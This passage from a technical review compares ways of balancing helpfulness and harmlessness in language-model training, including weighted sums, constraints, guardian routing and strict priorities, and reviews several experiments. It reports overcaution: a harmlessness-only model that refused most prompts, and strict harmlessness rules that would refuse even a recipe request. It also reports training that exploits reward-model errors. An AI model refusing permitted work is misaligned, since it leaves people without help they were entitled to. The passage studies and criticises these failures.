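Suppose there is no RLHF penalty and the multiplier λ changes in proportion to how far harmlessness is from the limit. A full answer falls short of the limit by 0.2, so λ rises slowly. A refusal exceeds it by 0.5, so λ falls two and a half times as fast. λ ends up oscillating around 1.14, with about five full answers for every two refusals. This produces the 71% mixture without anyone choosing a weight. With the RLHF penalty, the probabilities change gradually and λ can settle.

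The multiplier also measures how much average helpfulness is lost as the limit is tightened. At a multiplier of 1.14, raising the minimum average harmlessness by 0.01 lowers average helpfulness by about 0.011. This can help a developer decide whether a limit is too strict. But learning the weight does not make the partial answer more attractive, because the system still maximises a weighted sum at each step.

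### Adding a guardian to a finished model

Overman and Bayati's own method leaves existing models unchanged. A Primary model scores the candidate responses for helpfulness, and a Guardian, which can be another model or a human expert, scores them for harmlessness. For each prompt, the system does the following:

1. It keeps the responses whose helpfulness scores are within a fixed tolerance of the highest.
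2. If only one response remains, it gives that response.
3. Otherwise, the Guardian picks the most harmless of the remaining responses.

On the pyrotechnics prompt, a tolerance below 0.4 leaves only the full answer available. From 0.4 up to 0.8, the partial answer is also available, and the Guardian chooses it. At 0.8 or above, the refusal becomes available too, and the Guardian chooses that instead.

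The developer sets a budget for average lost harmlessness, and the method finds the smallest tolerance that meets it on a sample of past prompts. The loss on a prompt is the highest harmlessness score of any response minus the highest score among those the Primary kept. For losses between 0 and 1, the calculation adds a small safety margin:

[*n* / (*n* + 1)] × (average loss in the sample) + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ budget,

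where *n* is the number of prompts in the sample. With 500 prompts and a budget of 0.1, the average loss in the sample can be at most about 0.098. The expected loss on a new prompt is then within the budget, provided that new prompts resemble the old ones in the sense that their order carries no information. The guarantee does not require the models' scores to be well calibrated.

Overman and Bayati also prove, under stronger assumptions, that no other tolerance within the same budget gives much more helpfulness, and that the possible improvement shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. The guarantee still covers only the average loss of harmlessness. A full answer loses 0.7, so with a budget of 0.1 the system could give one on 14% of prompts like this if it lost nothing on the rest.

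Overman and Bayati tested the method on 3,552 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with two responses per prompt. They kept only prompts for which human annotators had judged one response more helpful and the other safer. GPT-4.1 scored helpfulness, and the Guardian picked the response whose harm humans had rated less severe on a scale from 0 to 3. The table shows averages over 30 trials, each using 500 prompts to set the tolerance and 500 to test the method.

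| Method | More helpful response chosen | Average excess severity | Prompts sent to the Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 51.9% | 0.676 | 0% |
| Budget of 0.5 | 44.3% | 0.482 | 36% |
| Budget of 0.3 | 32.5% | 0.245 | 72% |
| Budget of 0.1 | 21.4% | 0.080 | 92% |
| Guardian alone | 15.6% | 0 | 100% |

Average harm stayed within every budget. The method chose the more helpful response 1.2 to 3.7 percentage points more often than random routing between the two models, a modest gain. GPT-4.1 alone agreed with the annotators only slightly more often than a coin toss, so its scores gave the method little useful information. The Guardian, by contrast, had human severity ratings for every response, which a deployed system would not have. Overman and Bayati tested only choices from a fixed list, and they note that free-form text would need a specially designed measure of loss.

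### Finding every acceptable trade-off

A developer may want to see all the reasonable options before choosing one. Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2025), in *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback*, study how to find the Pareto optimal arms among those that meet given limits. With a minimum harmlessness of 0.4, the correct set for the pyrotechnics prompt consists of the careful partial answer and the refusal.

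The e-cAPE algorithm also gives a reason for rejecting each of the other arms. The full answer violates the limit. The careless answer also violates it and is dominated by the partial answer, so either reason is valid. In each round, the algorithm finds an arm whose status is still uncertain and the arm that comes closest to dominating it, then samples both. It stops when it can classify every arm with the required confidence.

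The number of samples needed depends on how close the responses are to the limit and to each other. The number needed to check that a response meets the limit is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its distance from the limit. The partial answer is 0.1 above the limit, so checking it takes about four times as many samples as rejecting the full answer, which is 0.2 below. Kone and colleagues prove that the algorithm's result is correct with at least the chosen probability, and that the number of samples it uses is close to the minimum for some difficult problems.

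One simulation used data from a trial of secukinumab, an arthritis drug, with four doses and a placebo. The algorithm had to find the best trade-offs among doses that were at least 40% effective and 40% non-toxic. The 75 mg dose was close to one of these limits and worse than the 150 mg dose. A method that first checked every dose against the limits used many samples on the 75 mg dose, while e-cAPE could reject it by comparing it with the 150 mg dose and needed fewer samples overall.

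The limits apply only to the final recommendation, so the algorithm may sample harmful arms while it learns. Kone and colleagues leave controlling such violations to future work. For an AI system, the method seems best suited to testing with raters before release. Someone must still choose between the partial answer and the refusal.

### Strict priorities

A priority order, or lexicographic order, compares responses on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties, just as dictionaries compare the second letters of two words only when the first letters match. The system refuses the pyrotechnics prompt if harmlessness comes first and answers it in full if helpfulness comes first, so neither order selects the partial answer.

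The winner is always Pareto optimal, because any response that beats it on a lower-priority objective must lose on a higher one. Learning the order is hard because noisy estimates almost never tie exactly. Tekin and Turğay give an example with two arms that both average 0.5 on the priority objective but average 1 and 0 on the other objective. A learner that always picks the arm with the highest estimate on the priority objective may pull the worse arm half the time forever.

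Their algorithm therefore uses a margin of tolerance. It groups similar contexts and estimates each arm's scores within each group. While the estimate for the arm that looks best on the priority objective is still too uncertain, the algorithm pulls that arm. Once it has enough data, it keeps all the arms that could plausibly be as good on that objective and picks the one with the highest optimistic score on the other.

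When the context is a single number and scores change smoothly with it, regret on both objectives grows roughly as *T*^(3/4). Tuning the algorithm for Pareto regret alone reduces the growth of Pareto regret to about *T*^(2/3), which is close to the best possible rate. But the bound on the second objective's regret then grows in proportion to *T*, which leaves that objective unprotected.

Xue, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Trade-offs*, share the usual objection to Pareto regret and also criticise an earlier measure for priority orders. That measure counts a loss on a lower-priority objective only when the chosen arm is exactly optimal on all the higher-priority ones. If harmlessness has priority and its best possible score is 1.0, a useless reply that scores 0.999 on harmlessness would add nothing to the regret for helpfulness.

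Xue and colleagues count the loss in every round. They prove that, for arms with *d* features, regret on the top objective grows roughly as *d*√*T*, which is almost the best possible rate. The bound for the second objective is larger by a factor of one plus a trade-off ratio. This ratio is the most that any arm gains over the optimal arm on the second objective for each unit it loses on the first. The learner needs an upper limit on the ratio in advance.

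In simulations of 50,000 rounds with three objectives, the algorithm's regret levelled off, while a method that optimised only the first objective had steadily growing regret on the third.

When harmlessness comes first, the trade-off ratio on the pyrotechnics prompt is about 1.14, because the full answer scores 0.8 higher than the refusal for helpfulness and 0.7 lower for harmlessness. On a recipe request, a good answer might also score 0.8 higher than a refusal for helpfulness, but only 0.001 lower for harmlessness. The ratio would then be 800, and the guarantee for helpfulness would be almost useless.

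Even a system that learned perfectly would refuse the recipe, because the strict rule requires it to. Reward models usually produce scores with many decimal places, so tiny differences like this one would decide the response to most prompts, and helpfulness would hardly ever count.

A developer can soften the rule by keeping only the responses whose harmlessness is within a set margin of the most harmless one, then choosing the most helpful of those. A margin of 0.01 is enough for the system to answer the recipe request. On the pyrotechnics prompt, the system chooses the partial answer with any margin from 0.4 up to 0.7. The margin sets a minimum harmlessness score that depends on the most harmless response to each prompt, so at least one response always qualifies. But if every candidate is dangerous, the system will still give one of them.

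### Choices and required judgements

The table applies each rule to the pyrotechnics prompt. Weights are equal where a rule uses them.

| Rule | Choice | Judgement someone must make |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Full answer | How much helpfulness offsets a unit of harm |
| Tchebycheff, applied to each response | Partial answer | How to weight shortfalls, and which candidates set the best available scores |
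| Product | Partial answer | Where zero lies on each scale |
| Power mean with *p* = 0.5 | Partial answer | How strongly to favour balance |
| Worst case, applied to each response | Partial answer | Which levels of helpfulness and harmlessness are equivalent |
| Harmlessness of at least 0.4 in every response | Partial answer | Where to set the minimum, and what to do if nothing meets it |
| Harmlessness of at least 0.4 on average | Full answer 71% of the time, refusal 29% | Whether safe responses can make up for harmful ones |
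| Conformal Arbitrage with a tolerance from 0.4 up to 0.8 | Partial answer | How much average harmlessness the system may give up |
| Constrained Pareto set with a minimum of 0.4 | Partial answer and refusal | Which of the acceptable responses to give |
| Strict priority on harmlessness | Refusal | Whether even the smallest difference in harm should decide |
| Strict priority on helpfulness | Full answer | Whether harm should matter only in a tie |

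## What experiments on language models show

If a weighted sum of rewards sacrifices helpfulness or harmlessness, some other training method should produce a model that scores higher on both. Several research groups report such models. Their results are easy to misread, because a model that scores higher on both objectives also has a higher weighted sum, for any positive weights. If a weighted-sum model is beaten on both objectives, on the scores and prompts used in its own training, then either its training failed to maximise the weighted sum or the RLHF penalty constrained it more than it constrained the other model.

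When each model scores higher on one measure, the two make different trade-offs, and the weighted-sum model might have matched the other's scores with different weights. The comparison therefore depends on whether the researchers tried several weights or only one.

### Training one assistant for both aims

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes early work on this conflict at Anthropic. The researchers collected separate human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, mostly using models with 52 billion parameters. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for help with text tasks and picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply.

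They trained one preference model (their term for a reward model) on a mixture of both datasets and used its score as the reward, rather than adding two scores together. Each dataset's share of the mixture acted as its weight.

Preference models trained mainly on one aim did much worse than chance on comparisons about the other, a clear sign of the conflict. Presumably a model that has learned to reward compliance will usually give a higher score to the reply that helps with the robbery. Preference models trained on a mixture of both learned to favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. An assistant trained only for helpfulness was far easier to provoke into harmful replies than one trained for both aims, which Bai and colleagues describe as very helpful and much less harmful. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up that starts from helpful-only models,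 also found that they were more harmful than models trained for both aims.

Larger preference models did better on both kinds of comparison, and the proportions of the training mixture affected them much less. Part of the conflict in small models therefore probably came from their limited ability to tell which prompts call for which behaviour. Similarly, RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard language tests but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues warn that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions. This warning applies to the more recent comparisons with weighted sums, which all train models of about seven billion parameters or fewer.

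### Weighted sums against gradient methods

In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They tested the resulting models on that dataset and on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. One reward model scored helpfulness and another harmlessness, in both training and the main test.

GAPO builds on an older method called MGDA, which combines the gradients of the two objectives into a direction that improves both scores by equal amounts. An objective's gradient is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the objective's score fastest. Before combining the gradients, GAPO divides each one by its length, or by the square of its length in a second version, so that the objective with more room for improvement gains more. The table shows the results on PKU-SafeRLHF.

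| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Responses rated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Weighted sum with adaptive weights | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, divided by length | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
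| GAPO, divided by squared length | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Both versions of GAPO dominate the adaptive weighted sum, which started with weights of one half and adjusted them during training. They do not dominate the two models trained for a single aim, although those models have serious drawbacks despite their high scores. The model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts.

Among the models in the table, the first version of GAPO has the highest weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness for any helpfulness weight between about 0.26 and 0.85. Its advantage therefore does not come from reaching a dent in the Pareto front, where no point maximises a weighted sum. Better training on an ordinary weighted sum, with a weight in that range, should have produced a total at least as high, so the result is evidence that weighted sums can be hard to maximise in practice.

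The Safe RLHF row is a real example of a limit on average harm that allows many harmful responses. The limit required an average harmlessness of at least 0, and the model averaged 1.83, yet nearly a third of its responses were rated harmful. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model was already so close to the limit that the weight on harmlessness soon fell.

A separate test compared fixed weighted sums with P-GAPO, a version of the method that accepts preferences, at helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. P-GAPO usually did better at the two middle weights, and the weighted sum did slightly better at the two extremes.

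P-GAPO is a kind of weighted sum, because it scales the two gradients to the same length and then adds them. If the helpfulness gradient is twice as long as the harmlessness gradient, equal nominal weights become effective weights of one third on helpfulness and two thirds on harmlessness. The same nominal weight can therefore represent different trade-offs in the two methods, as it can when a developer normalises each reward separately. Comparing whole Pareto fronts avoids this problem, but four points only roughly approximate a front.

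### A baseline with one fixed weighting

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) compares its method, PAMA, with a single fixed weighted sum and with MGDA-UB, an approximation of MGDA that needs less computation. One experiment trained GPT-2 (125 million parameters) to write positive, long film reviews. Another trained LLaMA-2 (seven billion parameters) to give harmless, long answers to prompts from HH-RLHF. The experiments did not test helpfulness.

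| Model | Objective | Weighted sum | MGDA-UB | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Positive sentiment | 1.62 | 1.47 | 2.32 |
| GPT-2 | Length | 1.23 | 1.19 | 1.42 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Harmlessness | −0.13 | −0.28 | 0.44 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Length | 5.35 | 9.08 | 3.14 |

On GPT-2, PAMA dominated the weighted sum. On LLaMA-2, none of the three models dominated another. PAMA's answers were the most harmless and the shortest, and MGDA-UB's were the least harmless and the longest. This is a different trade-off, seen in a single run of each method, though He and Maghsudi present it as a success for PAMA. PAMA has a higher weighted sum than MGDA-UB only if harmlessness gets more than about 79% of the weight.

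That figure is less surprising given the units of the length reward, which is the number of characters divided by 140. One more short sentence of 80 characters adds about 0.57. With equal weights, that would offset the whole difference in harmlessness between PAMA and the weighted-sum model, which is also about 0.57.

The same length reward may explain the clearest case of a lost objective in these experiments. He and Maghsudi trained the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL to give long, funny answers. The weighted sum made the answers longer but hardly any funnier, while PAMA improved both length and humour. The length reward can rise to 29, so it may have outweighed the humour score. Trying several weights, or first putting the two rewards on comparable scales, would have tested this.

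PAMA also ignores any response that does worse than expected on either objective, and otherwise trains on the smaller of the two improvements. Among the four pyrotechnics responses, it would favour the careful partial answer, as GD²PO's filter does. This preference for balance, which the weighted sum lacks, could account for part of the difference between the two methods.

The theory behind GAPO and PAMA concerns Pareto stationary points, where no small change to the parameters improves every objective. At any such point, some set of non-negative weights makes the weighted gradients cancel out, so ordinary training on a weighted sum with those weights would stop there too. The theory therefore does not show that either method can reach points that training on a weighted sum cannot.

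### A baseline that learns from logged responses

An earlier comparison used several weights but a much weaker kind of baseline. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) proposed HaM, which trains five policies together to cover as much hypervolume as possible, with most of their parameters shared. The baseline trained five separate models, with weights of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 on one of the objectives.

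HaM's Pareto front for helpfulness and harmlessness dominated the baseline's in two of three settings, in which models with 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters were trained on existing responses. In the third setting, the smaller model also learned from new responses of its own, and neither front dominated the other.

The baseline imitated logged responses, giving more importance to those with a higher weighted sum of rewards, whereas RLHF maximises that sum. If the logs contained the four pyrotechnics responses equally often, a perfectly trained model with equal weights would give the full answer 31% of the time, the careful partial answer and the refusal 29% each, and the careless answer 11%. Because this method keeps giving bad responses even when it works as intended, its defeat is weak evidence about RLHF with a weighted sum.

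Imitation also depends on having good examples. Gu and colleagues found that HH-RLHF contains many responses with middling scores and few with very high or very low ones. A method that imitates this data will have few examples of responses that do well on both objectives.

To draw the fronts, Mukherjee and colleagues grouped 200 prompts into clusters and plotted one point for each combination of policy and cluster. This adds another difficulty, because a point for recipe requests can dominate a point for questions about explosives. No system can answer one kind of request with a response to the other. Contextual Pareto regret avoids such comparisons by comparing only responses to the same prompt.

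### Choosing among several samples

*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* provides the fairest test of a weighted sum of rewards. It varies the weights and adjusts the RLHF penalty so that the trained models end up about equally far from the reference model, so a competing method cannot score higher just by moving further from it. The experiments train Alpaca 7B on HH-RLHF using 4-billion-parameter reward models, and evaluate the results with larger reward models built on a 32-billion-parameter model.

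The new method did not beat the weighted sum of rewards with one response per prompt, but it moved the Pareto front outward when four responses were sampled and one was chosen. The pattern was the same in tests with eight samples and in tests with Mistral 7B as the trained model.

A small example from the paper shows why. A response is a number *y* between 0 and 1. One user's reward is 1 − *y*², which is highest at 0, and another's is 1 − (1 − *y*)², which is highest at 1. A model trained on the equal-weight sum always answers 0.5, which gives each user 0.75. If each user can instead choose the better of two samples, the best model spreads its answers evenly between 0 and 1. A single random answer then gives each user only 0.67 on average, but the better of two gives 0.83.

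A model trained on the ordinary weighted sum loses this variety, so drawing extra samples adds little. This loss matters only if someone will choose among the samples. Gans's argument for keeping options open when preferences may change relies on a similar point.

The training objective measures helpfulness on the most helpful sample and harmlessness on the most harmless one. Suppose a model fully answers the pyrotechnics prompt half the time and refuses the other half. With four samples, the most helpful one averages 0.85 for helpfulness and the most harmless one averages about 0.86 for harmlessness, but no single response comes close to scoring 0.85 on both. A person looking for dangerous information would choose the full answer, so for safety the developer would have to choose instead, and would need a rule for doing so.

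### Safe-completions and refusal training

The best-known alternative to a weighted sum in a deployed product is OpenAI's safe-completion training, which multiplies the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Yuan and colleagues used it in GPT-5 and compared it with refusal training, which rewards a model for refusing when it should.

One comparison used two models that differed only in their safety training, and another used two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Each model gave four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The new training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on openly malicious prompts about the same. The remaining failures were less severe, and the models were substantially more helpful.

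The helpfulness score counts only responses that the grader considered safe, so it can hide an improvement. Suppose a model gives safe answers rated 4 out of 4 to half its prompts and unsafe answers to the rest. Its score is 4. If training replaces the unsafe answers with safe ones rated 2, the score falls to 3, although the model now gives safe help on every prompt. This effect is more likely to make the reported gains too small than too large.

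These results do not show that a product works better than a weighted sum, because neither model in the controlled pair used a weighted sum. Safe-completion training also changed the example answers that the model learned from, and it changed the definition of helpfulness to give credit for refusals that include an explanation and useful alternatives.

That last change could matter as much as the multiplication, because scoring refusals better could improve a weighted-sum system without changing how it combines scores. Suppose a refusal of the pyrotechnics prompt that points the user to professional standards and the manufacturer's data scores 0.4 for helpfulness instead of 0.1, and still scores 0.9 for harmlessness. Its product is 0.36, compared with 0.25 for the careful partial answer and 0.18 for the full answer. Its equal-weight sum is 0.65, which is also higher than the full answer's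 0.55. A weighted sum would now rank this refusal above the full answer at any helpfulness weight below about 0.58, up from 0.47 when the refusal scored 0.1 for helpfulness.

Later work in this direction includes *ALTSTEER* (2026), which keeps a model's decision about when to refuse and changes only how it refuses, so that the reply explains the refusal and offers something constructive. However, Uppaal and colleagues' results for high-level answers showed that less refusal does not guarantee safe help.

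Evaluations need to measure both how often a system refuses harmless prompts and how often it gives unsafe answers to harmful ones. A system that refuses everything gives no unsafe answers, and one that always complies never refuses a harmless prompt. Yuan and colleagues report results separately for benign, dual-use and malicious prompts, which exposes these failures when an average over all prompts can hide them.

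### Why an objective gets lost

A model can neglect helpfulness or harmlessness for at least five reasons, only some of which involve adding scores together.

The simplest explanation for a poor balance between helpfulness and harmlessness is a bad choice of weights. If harmlessness gets too little weight, the model does what the developer asked, and training it again with different weights will move it along the Pareto front. Experiments that use a single fixed weighting, like the PAMA experiments, cannot rule this out.

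Scores on different scales have the same effect but are harder to notice. In the GAPO experiment, the models trained for a single aim differ by 16.7 points on helpfulness and 24.8 on harmlessness, so equal weights count the full difference in harmlessness about one and a half times as much as the full difference in helpfulness. The length reward in the PAMA experiments is a more extreme case.

Conflicting gradients are a training problem. Suppose a model has only two parameters. The change (3, 0) raises helpfulness fastest, and the change (−1, 1) raises harmlessness fastest. The table shows each score's initial rate of change when the parameters move in the direction each method chooses.

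| Method | Direction | Change in helpfulness | Change in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | (1.00, 0.50) | +3.00 | −0.50 |
| MGDA | (0.18, 0.71) | +0.53 | +0.53 |
| GAPO, divided by length | (0.15, 0.35) | +0.44 | +0.21 |

Training on the weighted sum lowers harmlessness because the gain in helpfulness is six times as large. A long training run may recover the loss if the model can find responses that are better on both. If training stops early or gets stuck, the loss remains. Training on the weighted sum for longer, or starting from the rival method's finished model, would help show whether this happened. If the rival method's model scores higher on the weighted sum and penalty combined, the original run had not reached its maximum.

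A fourth cause is error in the reward models, which training can exploit. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a preference model on each half. They then trained an assistant against one preference model and checked its progress with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, so part of the apparent progress was false. Larger preference models were less prone to this problem.

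This test can miss errors that both halves share. If all the raters overlooked the same danger, both preference models would reward it. The harmlessness data had a shared weakness. Crowdworkers always picked the worse reply, so their conversations covered bad behaviour thoroughly but contained fewer examples of good behaviour. Bai and colleagues think this caused subtle problems in training.

In the GAPO experiments on HH-RLHF, the model trained only for helpfulness scored 9.44 on helpfulness, while the first version of GAPO scored 12.56. If helpfulness and harmlessness were in pure conflict, training for both could not produce a more helpful model than training for helpfulness alone. The helpfulness-only model may have overfitted to the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, since HH-RLHF was not used in fine-tuning.

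The conflicts that remain after these four causes are true conflicts, in which no available response does well on both objectives. Some will be permanent, because exact firing instructions help both the technician and the attacker. But a conflict can also arise because the candidate responses are poor. If a model has learned only to comply or refuse, its samples never include a constructive reply that would ease the conflict, so no rule for combining scores can select one.

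### Fronts for reward models and fronts for people

Nearly all the fronts in these experiments are based on reward model scores. In the main GAPO test, the same reward models guided the training and scored the results. Li and colleagues therefore also used GPT-4o to compare the models' answers, with 129 prompts for helpfulness and 83 for harmlessness. The reward models had given the two versions of GAPO almost equal average scores on HH-RLHF, 11.19 and 11.23, but GPT-4o's comparisons clearly favored the first version. The ranking of two methods can thus depend on the judge, and GPT-4o's judgments may also differ from people's.

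Using a larger reward model as the judge, as the inference-aware experiments do, guards against some errors of the smaller one, but it does not help with preferences that no single score can express. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three responses. The first beats the second in two thirds of judgements, and the second beats the third and the third beats the first by the same margin. No set of scores fits these results, because the first response would have to score both higher and lower than the third.

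Reasonable people can produce such a circle. Suppose three equally large groups rate the pyrotechnics responses for helpfulness:

- The first group ranks the full answer highest, then the careful partial answer, then the refusal.
- The second ranks the partial answer highest, then the refusal, then the full answer.
- The third dislikes half-measures and ranks the refusal highest, then the full answer, then the partial answer.

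The reward model that best fits these judgements gives all three responses the same helpfulness score. Because the refusal is the most harmless, it dominates the other two, and the Pareto front shrinks from three responses to one. Two of the three groups find the full answer more helpful than the partial one, but the learned scores don't reflect this.

Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and the other from disagreements that no single score can fit. Describing the responses in more detail reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it reveals more circular preferences. In tests on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

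Random error also pushes a measured front outward, because a model whose scores happen to be too high is more likely to be on it. The effect grows with the number of points and shrinks with the number of prompts used to score each one. Scoring the models on the front again, with new prompts and new judges, would show how much of their lead was due to chance.

### Measuring contextual Pareto regret

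The comparisons of GAPO, PAMA, HaM and inference-aware training report average scores, fronts or win rates, but not contextual Pareto regret, which cannot be inferred from the averages. A system that always gives the most harmless response has zero regret, so the model that Li and colleagues trained only for harmlessness could have had zero regret despite an average helpfulness of −7.21. GAPO's balanced averages do not show how often a better response to the same prompt was available.

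A researcher could estimate the measure without training any new models:

1. Collect several responses to each prompt from all the models under comparison.
2. Score every response for helpfulness and harmlessness.
3. For each response that a model gave, find the Pareto gap against all the other responses to that prompt.
4. Average the gaps for each model.

Normal testing already produces some of the necessary data. Yuan and colleagues generated four responses per prompt from each model, so a comparison of two models would have eight candidates for each prompt. Even with accurate scores, the regret calculated from them would be a lower limit, because there may be a better response that neither model produced.

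Inaccurate scores push the estimated regret upward. Suppose two responses are equally good on both objectives, and the four scores contain independent random errors. Half the time, one response will appear to dominate the other, and the estimated regret will be above zero although the true regret is zero. Adding candidates increases the error, because regret is measured against whichever rival looks best. Researchers can remove much of the error by having one group of raters pick the strongest rival and a second group measure its lead.
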